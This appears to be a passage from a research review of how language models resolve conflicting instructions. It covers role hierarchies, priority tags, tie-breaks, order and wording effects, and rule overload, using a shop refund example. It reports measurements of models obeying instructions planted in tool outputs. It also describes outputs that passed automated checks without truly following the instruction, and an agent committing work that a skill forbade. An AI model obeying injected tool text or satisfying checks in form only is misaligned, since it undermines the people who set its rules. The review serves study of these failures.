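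In 499 scenarios where a user request conflicted with a rule in the system message, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 95.6% for Gemma 4 31B, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. These averages give equal weight to each type of rule. When instructions in a tool's output conflicted with the user's request, the models resisted them 69.6% of the time on average, with a much wider range, from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

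Compliance also varied with the rule. Models stayed within a permitted topic 97.1% of the time. They complied 89.5% of the time when the system message prohibited one tool, but only 53.2% of the time when it prohibited all tools. The template's rule in the refund example restricts one tool under one condition, so it is closer to the single-tool prohibition, though McCauley and colleagues did not test approval rules of that kind.

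The best recent models follow system messages far more often than GPT-4o did in *Control Illusion*, but the two tests differ too much to measure the improvement. McCauley and colleagues had no same-channel control, and a refusal could count as a pass when the rule was a prohibition. Many of the users in their test openly ask the model to break a rule, for example by saying a forbidden word, and a model may resist such a request whatever rank the request has. The evidence that a model respects rank is strongest for Gemma 4 31B, which did well in this test and also showed the largest effect in the experiment with the control. McCauley and colleagues break down results for 12 models in their main text, but these do not include GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began to roll out in ChatGPT in July 2026.

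### What happens inside the models

Researchers have also looked for the choice between instructions in a model's internal state. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from these activations which instruction the reply will follow. The probe usually uses the activations at the last token before the reply begins.

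Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 120,000 prompts, an enlarged version of Geng and colleagues' data. The probes scored above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and their accuracy levelled off around the tenth of the model's 32 layers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best probe for the same model was right 97% of the time. Their best results for two other models came from tokens in the reply, with 95% at the last token for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% at the first token for gpt-oss-20b.

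Models have such consistent preferences that a classifier can predict 80% of Llama's outcomes from the pair of instructions, their wording and their positions alone. Activations add only 17 points to reach the 97% figure. Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that a model that produces two different outcomes must represent the difference somewhere. At the last token before the reply, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to write JSON, not how it assesses who has authority.

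One of their checks supports this more modest reading. They trained probes on one category of instruction and tested them on others. Average accuracy was 50% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56% for gpt-oss-20b, where guessing gives 50%. If the probes had detected a general signal that the system message will prevail, they should have worked across categories.

Zeng also compared the probes for different kinds of authority. The direction that predicts obedience to the system message was almost unrelated to the directions for three social cues (CEOs, *Nature* and majorities), with similarities between −0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Zeng takes this as a sign that the model handles roles and social cues separately. The directions for the social cues were slightly more similar to each other, at 0.10 to 0.13.

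A second method estimates how strongly the words of each instruction push the model towards or away from the first word of its reply. In 26% of the prompts with a system–user conflict, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, and the system's instruction pushed towards the chosen word in only 11% of those cases. In conflicts between a majority and a minority, the instructions pushed in opposite directions in 16% of prompts, and the majority's instruction pushed towards the chosen word in 72% of those. Llama's internal state thus reflects the opposition between system and user but gives the system no advantage. The method considers only the first word, which may indicate the language of a reply but is a poor guide to its length.

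Probes show only that information is present in the activations. Steering tests whether the model uses that information by changing the activations during generation and checking whether the reply changes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the average of the directions found by four probes, one for each of four pairs of instructions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%, counting only coherent replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 16%, so a direction that predicts the outcome well can still be ineffective for steering.

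Even the successful steering left two of the eight arrangements almost unchanged, and its outputs sometimes passed the checking program without following the instruction. In one case, the system message required the present tense, but the steered model avoided the past tense by writing in the future tense.

Zeng's attempt shows how steering results can mislead. Zeng tried to make Llama obey system messages more by adding the difference between its average activations for majority cues and for system messages. This seemed to work when the system message required the word "like" at least ten times and the user message required it fewer than twice, as the steered model used it 20 times. But when the two requirements were swapped, the model used the word 339 times, which showed that steering had made it repeat "like" regardless of which message required it.

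These experiments require access to a model's internal numbers and used small open models, so they don't support conclusions about GPT 5.4 or Claude. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, they cover only formatting and style, and don't show whether the model would detect a conflict between two refund policies or report it.

### When several authors share one role

The vendor's template, the shop's setting and the engineer's tool description may all arrive in the developer message. The hierarchy ranks that message above the customer's, but it does not rank the instructions inside it. In the formula from Guo and colleagues, the developer's set contains the responses that satisfy every developer instruction. If two of those instructions conflict, the set is empty and cannot overlap with any other set. Read literally, the formula then discards every developer instruction, including those that don't conflict.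 Guo and colleagues' training tasks avoid this problem because the conflicting message always has a lower rank.

The role assigned to a text can also misrepresent its author's authority. If a search tool returns the legal department's 14-day policy, the policy arrives in a tool message and ranks below the support manager's 30-day setting. If the application pastes the same policy into the developer message, the two have equal rank. An engineer's choice about how to deliver the policy changes its rank, even though the legal department's authority within the shop stays the same.

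*Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines conflicts that message role cannot resolve because both instructions are in the same system message. Each test prompt gives the model two clashing personas and tells it to respond as a single person who is both. The model gets 20 ordinary tasks for each of eight persona pairs, with 10 tasks related to each persona.

Under OpenAI's rule, the later of two instructions of equal rank prevails, which would give the shop an answer. But the order of fragments in a composed prompt depends on how the software joins them, not on which author wrote last or changed their mind. The 30-day rule could therefore prevail over a newer policy because a programmer placed tenant settings after retrieved documents.

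## Setting a priority between fragments of equal rank

An instruction hierarchy cannot settle a conflict between two instructions of the same rank. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) call an instruction active unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. By this definition, two conflicting instructions of equal rank both stay active, and no reply can satisfy both.

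The vendor of the shop's assistant can supply the missing priority in three ways. It can state a general tie-break, such as "the later instruction wins". It can tag each fragment with a priority for the model to compare. Or it can write code that picks the winning fragment before the application sends the prompt.

### Tie-breaks applied to the refund

A general tie-break takes only one sentence in the template and covers every conflict, including those nobody foresaw. But common tie-breaks give different results for the customer who wants a refund on day 20 without a supervisor's approval. The table is for a prompt that contains the template first, then the tenant setting, the retrieved policy and the tool description.

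| Tie-break | Result on day 20 |
|---|---|
| Later in the prompt wins | Refund at once, because the tool description comes last |
| More recently written wins | The 14-day policy beats the 30-day setting, but the rest depends on the dates of the other two fragments |
| Stricter wins | Refuse |
| More specific wins | No refund without approval, but no choice between the two refund windows |

The first result depends on the prompt's layout. Anthropic's interface places tool definitions before the developer's own text, so the retrieved policy would come last there and the assistant would refuse. The vendor could reverse the shop's refund decision just by switching model providers.

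Favoring the most recently written fragment avoids this problem, but a composed prompt rarely shows dates, and a recent date may mean only that someone corrected a typo. This tie-break works best when one authority wrote both rules and presumably meant the second to replace the first.

Preferring the stricter rule makes sense for tools that move money, because a shop can correct a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken payment. It makes less sense if the shop has advertised a 30-day window. Many conflicts, such as one between replying in English and replying in French, have no stricter side.

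Giving priority to the more specific instruction resolves part of the refund conflict. The approval rule takes priority over the tool description because it covers only refunds that lack approval, while the tool description covers every request for money back. The 14-day policy's instruction to refuse also takes priority over the tool description, because it covers only requests made after day 14. But neither refund window is more specific than the other, so the assistant still cannot tell whether to refuse or to ask a supervisor.

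### A priority tag on every instruction

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, first released in April 2026) proposes that software should label each instruction with its own priority. The paper argues that roles provide fewer than five ranks, which developers fix during training, whereas an agent can receive instructions from any number of tools, skills and other agents. The proposed scheme keeps the ranking by role and adds a finer ranking among instructions with the same role.

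The software puts a priority tag before each instruction and a closing marker after it. Priority tags are either ordinal or scalar. An *ordinal* tag gives a rank, such as "Privilege 2", and the instruction with the lower number takes priority. A *scalar* tag gives a value, such as "z=82", and the instruction with the higher value takes priority. Scalar tags make it easier to add a source later, because a new value can go between two existing ones without renumbering.

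A rule placed before the tagged text directs the model to follow as many instructions as possible and, in a conflict, to prefer the one with the better priority. If the priorities are equal, the later instruction takes precedence, so the scheme still uses a general tie-break.

One task asks for a Python function that computes hexagonal numbers and adds 12 style instructions. Three of them concern the license notice: use the MIT license (priority 1), use the Apache license (2), or include no license (10). The MIT license wins. Four more concern the length of variable names: at least three characters (3), at least five (5), exactly one (8), or at most two (11). The first two are compatible, so both win, and the model must use names of at least five characters. In total, six of the 12 instructions win.

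Deciding which instructions to follow is harder when conflicts form a chain. Suppose priority 1 limits a reply to 50 words, priority 2 requires an 80-word extract from the returns policy, and priority 3 forbids quoting the policy. The word limit overrides the extract. Under Kariyappa and Suh's definition, the ban on quoting is also inactive because it conflicts with the higher-priority extract, even though the extract has already been ruled out. The alternative is to go through the instructions in priority order and keep each one that is compatible with those already kept, as Guo and colleagues' formula does with roles. This keeps the ban, which better fits the rule to follow as many instructions as possible.

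Working down the list also handles three instructions that conflict only as a group, such as the word limit, notice and quotation in the earlier example, by dropping the one with the lowest priority.

Choosing the numbers requires care because a tag ranks an instruction against all others, not only the one its author had in mind. If the shop gives the legal department's policy priority 1 and the approval rule priority 2, the policy overrides the 30-day setting, as intended. But if no supervisor is available on day 10, when the policy requires a refund, the policy also overrides the approval rule. The shop probably wanted the legal department to decide only the length of the window. Giving the approval rule priority 1 prevents the policy from overriding it.

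### How well models follow the tags

Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on 853 tasks. In 427, the model solves a short Python problem under 12 style instructions, each with its own priority. Each of these tasks has six winning instructions and an average of 9.8 conflicting pairs. The other 426 use prompts from 46 real agents. They have up to seven priority levels and average 12.8 winning and 6.6 losing instructions. In one, a therapist agent is told to share stories of breakups, but a higher-priority instruction forbids all personal stories.

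Each conflict is within a single message, and none is disguised as an attack. The researchers assigned priorities at random, so a model can't succeed by following whichever instruction sounds more sensible. In one task, an instruction to leave at least two edge cases unhandled outranks an instruction to solve the problem fully.

An output passes only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and code must also pass unit tests, which check that the program works. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of all tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. Their higher scores on the coding tasks imply that GPT-5.4 passed only about 18% of the agent tasks and Opus 4.6 about 15%.

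A later version of the paper adds newer models on the coding tasks:

| Model | Passed unit tests | Followed every winning style instruction | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 67.9% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 65.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.6% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 57.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.4% | 54.1% | 50.4% |

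The newer models wrote working code slightly more often than their predecessors but did not follow the priorities any better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 ran with more random sampling than the others, so the small differences between models may not mean much. Both companies have since released stronger models.

Reasoning before answering helps a lot. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at high effort. The two Claude models tested this way did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, because with it off they worked through the conflicts in the visible reply. They recovered at medium and high effort. Longer reasoning alone does not ensure a high pass rate. The largest Qwen 3.5 model typically wrote about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, against roughly 1,000 for GPT-5.4, and passed 41.0%.

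To measure the effect of more levels, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the coding tasks. The first had six instructions at six levels and no conflicts, the second had eight levels and up to four conflicting pairs, and the third had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicting pairs. In every version, the model had to follow six instructions. Scores fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one version to the next, and the total drop ranged from 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the number of conflicts and the length of the prompt rose with the number of levels, so the experiment shows the effect of adding overridden instructions, not whether 12 levels would be harder than six with the same number of conflicts.

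The format of the tags also affects scores, although it should not. Replacing ordinal tags with scalar ones, without changing which instruction should win, lowered GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0. It raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 2.3 points and Qwen3.5-122B's by 5.9, so neither format is best for every model. The researchers also changed the scalar values by up to three without changing their order. Average scores moved by less than five points, but between 3.7% and 17.1% of tasks switched between passing and failing, depending on the model. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

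Zhang and colleagues intend only the order of the priorities to count, so 91 beats 82 exactly as it beats 12. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, train models with a method that penalizes a wrong choice more heavily when the two sources are further apart in rank, and when the source that should have won ranks high. This makes sense for attacks, where a tool output that overrides the platform's policy is more dangerous than a document that overrides a user's request. But a larger gap in rank between two departments of one shop need not make a mistake more serious.

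### How much the strict scoring explains

A model can follow most instructions and still fail most tasks. If it follows each of six winning instructions with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all six with probability *p*⁶. GPT-5.4's 67.9% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.94, and Opus 4.6's 56.7% to about 0.91. The agent tasks have 12.8 winning instructions on average, and GPT-5.4's pass rate of about 18% on them corresponds to a *p* of roughly 0.87. These figures are rough because mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

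In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models one pair of conflicting instructions at a time. Each instruction was tagged with a priority from 1 to 6, under a rule that the lower number wins. They ran the Qwen models with and without reasoning, for 26 configurations in total. Among replies that clearly followed one instruction or the other, the share that followed the right one ranged from 51% to 99%.

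The table compares results for the three models that appear in both studies. The single-conflict figures are for runs with reasoning, and the last column also counts replies that followed neither instruction as failures.

| Model | Followed every winning style instruction | Value of *p* this implies | Followed the right instruction in a single conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.7% | 0.65 | 70% |
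| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.3% | 0.71 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 31.6% | 0.83 | 79% |

The tasks differ enough that the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that strict scoring accounts for much of the gap between a model's success on a single conflict and its success on a whole task. Tags are still not dependable. No model followed the right instruction in as many as 95% of all complete replies in any of the 26 configurations. The best, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning, did so in 87%.

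Strict scoring can't explain why scores fall as conflicts increase, because the version without conflicts used the same scoring and also had six winning instructions. The hardest version has the same statistics as the benchmark's own coding tasks, where Sonnet 4.6 passed 39.1%. Sonnet scored 24.1 points lower on the hardest version than on the one without conflicts, which implies that it passed about 63% without conflicts. It therefore failed more than a third of the tasks even when it only had to write working code and follow six compatible instructions.

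Faulty checks may lower the scores on the agent tasks. A person reviewed 100 checks for the instructions that a language model had written, and judged 81 faithful, 11 unclear and 8 incorrect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of at least about 80% is attainable. But the 81% is per check, and a task with several checks can fail because of one faulty check. However, they note that many of the flawed checks would still judge most replies correctly.

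A model can also fail to satisfy a winning instruction for several reasons. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish three stages: identifying the relevant instructions, working out which are active, and writing a reply that satisfies them. Tags help only with the second stage, so a model can correctly work out that variable names need five characters and still write a shorter one.

For the shop, the single-conflict figure is the more useful estimate of how likely a tag is to resolve the conflict over the refund window. The strict score is closer to the chance that an entire reply follows every priority in a long prompt.

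### Choosing the winner in code

The vendor can avoid relying on the model's judgment if the application stores both refund windows as numbers. Its code can use the legal department's number if there is one and the manager's otherwise, and insert it into the template. The model then receives only "Allow refunds within 14 days". The outcome is the same on every run, and a programmer can test it without calling a model.

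Coding agents already use code of this kind for skills. The same skill name can exist in a project's folder, which everyone working on the project shares, and in a developer's personal folder. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, compare what four agents do when this happens:

| Agent | Which skill it offers the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal one |
| Gemini CLI | The project's |
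| Copilot CLI | The project's |
| Codex | Both |

When a personal skill conflicts with a project skill, preferring the personal one lets developers adapt a shared skill to their own habits, while preferring the project's keeps a team's work consistent. The implementation guide for the skill format calls giving the project's skill priority a universal convention, but Anthropic, which created the format, gives the personal skill priority in Claude Code. A developer who switches between Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the same project can therefore get different instructions from the same request without changing any file.

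Claude Code also has an enterprise level, which an organization manages centrally. Enterprise skills override both personal and project skills, much as a platform setting overrides a tenant's. Skills from a plugin, an add-on package, never override others. Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the skill's name and lists it alongside any other skill that shares the original name, as it does for skills in nested folders.

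Precedence rules can surprise the people they affect. In a public issue report that Yan and colleagues cite, a developer asked for a project's "self-improvement" skill. The agent instead used a personal copy with the same name that targeted a different repository. The developer discovered this only from the output.

The rules also depend on how well the software controls what the model can read. When Yan and colleagues gave Claude Code a personal skill with the same name as a project skill, the list of skills always showed the personal version. The models still read the overridden project files in 29.2% of runs because those files remained on disk. An application that selects one refund policy should therefore keep the rejected policy out of the documents the model can search.

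Code can compare names, dates, numbers and yes-or-no settings, but not the meaning of free text. In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, a project had a skill called "checkpoint", which saved a note about unfinished work and forbade committing that work to the project's history. A similar skill was in a folder called "checkpoint-2". Because the folder names differed, no precedence rule applied, and the model used the second skill and committed the work.

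In the refund example, code can compare 14 with 30, but it can't detect that "give customers plenty of time to change their minds" might conflict with either. A language model could compare the meanings before the application sends the prompt, but it would also make mistakes, as Baker and colleagues found with police policies. Developers could instead turn important rules into structured settings. For example, if the payment system required a supervisor's approval code for every refund, the wording of the tool description would no longer determine whether a refund is paid.

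### Whether one ordering can serve every context

Tie-breaks, tags and code all rely on someone being able to say which instruction should win. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (March 2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues question whether a single fixed ordering could be right in every context. They describe a model's priorities as a graph whose points are instructions or values, such as accuracy. An arrow runs from A to B if the model favors A over B in a given context. They leave open how to measure "favors", but suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to each choice.

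A ranking such as "system, then user, then retrieved text" is a simple path through this graph. Tang and colleagues argue that the arrows change with the user, the earlier conversation, the time, and information from tools. In one example, a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails without senders' names, for privacy, and then asks who sent one of them. If the model always put privacy first, it would withhold the name from the person who set the restriction. In another example, a novelist ranks creativity above factual accuracy, while a researcher ranks accuracy above economic value. This doesn't strictly show a reversal, because the novelist and the researcher are comparing accuracy with different values, though the researcher would presumably rank accuracy above creativity too.

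The paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, but Laddha and colleagues provide some related evidence. They show that two models can make the same choice between every pair of sources and still pick different winners when three sources conflict. They then used a model's choices between pairs to estimate one fixed strength for each source. Adding these strengths to a forecast based on position improved predictions of larger conflicts in 15 of the 26 configurations. A fixed ranking of sources therefore doesn't fully describe how these models behave.

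Tang and colleagues also point out that the arrows can form a loop, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. A set of written rules can have the same problem. Suppose the shop prefers the more specific of two rules, or the newer one if neither is more specific, and a customer returns a kettle bought in a sale. Three rules apply:

- Kettles: full refund (2024)
- Sale items: exchange only (2025)
- Kitchen goods: store credit only (2026)

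The kettle rule beats the kitchen rule because it is more specific. The kitchen rule beats the sale rule because it is newer, and the sale rule beats the kettle rule for the same reason. Each comparison is reasonable, but together they produce no winner.

Numbered tags cannot form a loop, because numbers have an order. To assign them, someone at the shop has to decide which of the three comparisons to overrule. They can do this even if the model's preferences form a loop, because the graph describes what the model does, not what the shop wants.

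Priorities that depend on context are harder to set. The shop might want the 30-day rule to take priority for faulty kettles and the 14-day rule to take priority when customers have changed their minds. No fixed ordering of the two fragments can do this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could compute priorities while it runs, so the shop could choose the tags for each request. That works if the customer selects a reason for the return from a menu. If the reason appears only in the customer's message, a model has to interpret it before anyone can assign the priority.

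## Whether order and wording decide which instruction wins

If nobody has set a priority between two conflicting fragments, which one the model follows may depend on their positions in the prompt and their wording. People often claim that the later instruction wins. Researchers call a tendency to favor the later of two texts *recency* and a tendency to favor the earlier one *primacy*.

Experiments on order cover several problems, and a result on one of them doesn't settle the others. Order might affect:

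- which of two contradictory instructions a model follows
- which rules a model drops when it has many compatible ones
- whether a model finds a passage in a long text

The shop's assistant has to choose between refund windows of 14 and 30 days, may leave the case number out of a reply, and may miss a clause deep in a long returns policy. Only the choice between refund windows involves a conflict. A model that fails to follow rules near the end of a long list might still tend to follow the later of two contradictory rules.

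### Moving a contradictory constraint

He and colleagues tested the claim on requests for emails, stories, reviews and other texts. Each request contained several constraints, and they added another that contradicted one of them. For example, a request for an email that opens with a set greeting might also ask that it open with an apology.

Each prompt had two versions, one with the new constraint after the original ones and one with it before them. The experiment covered 100 prompts each for conflicts over content, keywords and set phrases. GPT-4o judged which constraints each reply satisfied, and its judgments matched human labels in 90 of 100 sampled cases.

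The models followed each constraint, new or original, more often when it came last than when it came first. Since the researchers compared each constraint with itself in another position, a preference for what one of them required can't explain the result.

This supports the claim for a single user's writing request, but in a composed prompt, a later fragment doesn't mean that someone changed their mind. The experiment also left out conflicts over length, format and style, and no model in the study is newer than September 2025.

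### Separating order from word preference and framing

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) found the opposite tendency in Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different words. For example, an official guideline might recommend running a project with Agile, while a newer team update might recommend Waterfall. Fitch then asked which one to use and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word as its answer.

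The score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of Waterfall's probability divided by Agile's. At 0, the two words are equally likely. At +1, Waterfall is about 2.72 times as likely as Agile, or 73% against 27%, and at +2 it is about 7.39 times as likely. Negative scores mean that Agile is more likely, by the same ratios.

A score of +1 could have several causes. The model might simply produce the word Waterfall more readily, it might trust updates more than guidelines, or it might favor whichever document comes first. *Counterbalancing* separates these causes by running every arrangement of order, label and content. Here that takes four prompts per pair of words. The scores in this table are invented:

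| Score | First document | Second document | Preference for Waterfall, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.1 |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.7 |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.3 |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.9 |

Adding and subtracting the scores in different ways isolates each cause:

- Word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4 = 1.6 / 4 = 0.4
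- Framing effect = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4 = 4.0 / 4 = 1.0
- Position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4 = −1.2 / 4 = −0.3

The framing formula adds the scores where the update recommends Waterfall and subtracts those where the guideline does. The position formula adds the scores where Waterfall comes second and subtracts those where it comes first, so a negative result means the model favors the first document. The three effects together reproduce every score in the table. For example, e₁ is 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.1, and e₄ is 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.9.

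A further combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, checks the design. It should be close to zero unless something is wrong, and here it is exactly zero.

Testing fewer arrangements can give the wrong answer. Always putting Waterfall second would yield only 1.1 and −0.9. Their average, +0.1, suggests a slight preference for the later document, though this model favors the earlier one. Swapping the documents but never the words would yield 1.1 and 1.7. Their average, 1.4, overstates the effect of framing because it includes the model's preference for the word. In Fitch's pilot data, word preferences produced a false swing of 1.58 nats when they weren't cancelled out.

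### What moved Gemma's answers

Fitch ran ten versions of the experiment, varying the documents' headings and sentences. The model favored the first document in all ten, by an average of between 0.17 and 0.88 nats. If nothing else influenced the choice, the first document's word would have a 54% chance of being chosen at the low end and a 71% chance at the high end. The nat values are distances from a neutral midpoint, so moving a word from second place to first shifts the score by twice as much.

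Four of the versions show how much the size of the effect depends on wording:

| Headings | Both documents use the same sentence | The documents use different sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "Document A" | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Guideline and update | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Primacy was strongest when the two documents were identical apart from the recommended word. Informative headings weakened it, although the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is small enough to be chance. The comparison between the columns is also imperfect, because Fitch could average over both ways of assigning sentences to the documents only when the sentences differed.

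Fitch concludes that nobody can say in general how much it matters to put an instruction first, because the effect depends on the prompt's template and not on the model. A vendor who measures this effect and then rewords the template would have to measure it again.

Framing mattered more than position when both the heading and the sentence described the source. In the clearest version, the documents had sentences such as "Agile is the required configuration for project planning, per official guidelines" and "Waterfall is the newly updated specification for project planning, effective now". The framing effect was 1.05 nats, about four times the position effect of 0.27. At these averages, the model favors the team update over the official guideline in either order, giving the update's word a 79% chance when the update comes first and 69% when it comes second.

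That ratio comes from a single version, in which the sentences opened with the recommended word. When they ended with it instead, the framing effect fell by half, to about 2.5 times the position effect. The experiment can't show whether the heading or the sentence had the larger effect, because Fitch always changed them together.

For the shop, this suggests that labelling the 14-day policy as new and in force might have more effect than moving it up or down the prompt. But the study covers one small model and 13 pairs of English nouns from project management. The prompts were short, and the model answered in a single word without reasoning first. It also reported what documents recommend, which is not quite the same as choosing which of two instructions to obey. Labels also work better on some models than on others. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, attributing a rule to a CEO clearly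 made only one of three models follow it more often.

### Why neither direction is a law

He et al. found that models favored later instructions, while Fitch found that they favored earlier ones. The experiments differed in models, task and output length, any of which could explain the disagreement.

*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found that the effect of order varied in direction. When an image or audio clip contradicted a piece of text, models gave the image or clip more weight if it came last. When the researchers replaced the image with a second text, the order effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations. These texts were conflicting evidence, not conflicting instructions. Telling models to trust the image in a conflict did not remove the order effect. Between 89% and 145% of the original effect remained, so in some cases it grew.

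Theory doesn't settle whether models favor earlier or later text. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that primacy is unavoidable in models that process text from start to finish, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The computation needed to remove the effect exactly grows with the number of possible orders, which is 24 for four fragments and 3,628,800 for ten. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measured small, older models such as GPT-2 on short stretches of text and found that recency grew from layer to layer while primacy stayed weak. A model could have a built-in bias towards early text and still favor late text overall if its training or the task has a stronger opposite effect.

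In the experiment with clashing personas, order had only a small effect. The vendor of the shop's assistant therefore can't rely on either rule. It can find out which refund window wins only by running its own prompt with the two windows in both orders, and with each window in each fragment.

### Commands and statements of fact

Like headings and labels, the phrasing of a rule might matter. An author can write the same rule as a command, such as "never use this tool", or as a fact, such as "this tool: disabled".

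Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, compared these phrasings in the system prompt of Claude Code. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, 22 of which could be removed without breaking the agent, and used a model to translate the prompt into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Four models then answered test messages in English, each designed to show whether the model followed a particular block.

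One block restricts what the agent may do while committing code (saving changes to the project's history). Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this block perfectly in English and never in Mandarin. Mason rewrote it as a flat list, with entries such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools", and Haiku then followed it perfectly in Mandarin too. Averaged over the four models, the variance between languages fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029. None of the 21 blocks Mason left alone changed as much, which gives a p-value of 0.045, the lowest possible with 21 controls.

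Mason also measured whether the blocks help or hinder one another by removing them in pairs and scoring how well Haiku followed instructions overall. In English, removing blocks lowered the average score by 0.116. In Spanish, it raised the score by 0.010, so the instructions seemed to interfere with one another. Mason then rewrote three of about eleven commands in the Spanish prompt as statements of fact. After that, removing blocks lowered the Spanish score by 0.055, and three blocks that Mason had not rewritten also went from hindering to helping.

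Mason's explanation is that models treat commands as exercises of authority, whose force varies between languages, while statements of fact carry over unchanged. The data fit other explanations too:

- The rewritten commit block replaced a chain of conditions with a simple list, so its structure may have helped more than its tone.
- In a separate comparison, Mason counts direct commands such as "Do X" as declarative, together with statements of fact. The finding that conditional workflows varied 2.9 times as much between languages therefore shows nothing about commands as such.
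- One Spanish block originally opened with words that mean "you must proactively use". The new version opens by listing the tool as available, which is a weaker requirement.

The Spanish results come from Haiku alone, with three trials per test, and no native speaker checked the translations. The paper also gives two different scores for Gemini on the original commit block in Mandarin, 1.00 in one passage and 0.00 in another.

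None of the tests measured which of two contradictory instructions a model follows. Rewriting the vendor's template line as "refunds without a supervisor's approval: disabled" might make the rule more reliable for shops that work in several languages, but Mason's results don't show whether a model would then follow it over the engineer's instruction to call the refund function.

### When there are too many rules

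A model can also break a rule that conflicts with no other, just because the prompt contains so many. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules were always present, including a word range, a fixed first word and a fixed closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words, and a program checked every rule. The table shows how often an essay followed all its rules.

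| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or more rules, no model wrote a perfect essay. Strict scoring explains part of this, as it did with the priority tags, but the models also followed each rule less reliably as more were added. If Sonnet 5 had stayed as reliable as it was with 10 rules, 77% of its 40-rule essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴), but only 24% were. Reliability fell even though the added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones.

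Eliav also moved the whole block of rules between the system prompt and the start of the user's message. With 160 rules, putting the block in the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

IFScale, a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, has models write a business report that follows up to 500 rules, each requiring a particular word. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of IFScale's 20 models followed only 68% of the 500. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost flawless up to a certain number of rules and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When there were many rules, most errors were omissions.

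Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared errors in the first and last thirds of the list. The two were about equal when there were few rules. At 150 to 200 rules, models broke late rules noticeably more often than early ones, and at the highest numbers the errors were evenly spread again. So in a long list of compatible rules, models can be more likely to follow the early ones, contrary to the claim that later instructions win.

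For shorter lists, Elder and colleagues found no consistent link between an instruction's position and how often models followed it. They gave five open models up to ten compatible instructions in shuffled order, and instructions in the middle generally did no worse than those at either end. Compliance did fall as the list grew, from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten for the best model, Llama-3.3-70B. Kutomanov describes another test, with 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored early words and Llama 3 8B favored late ones.

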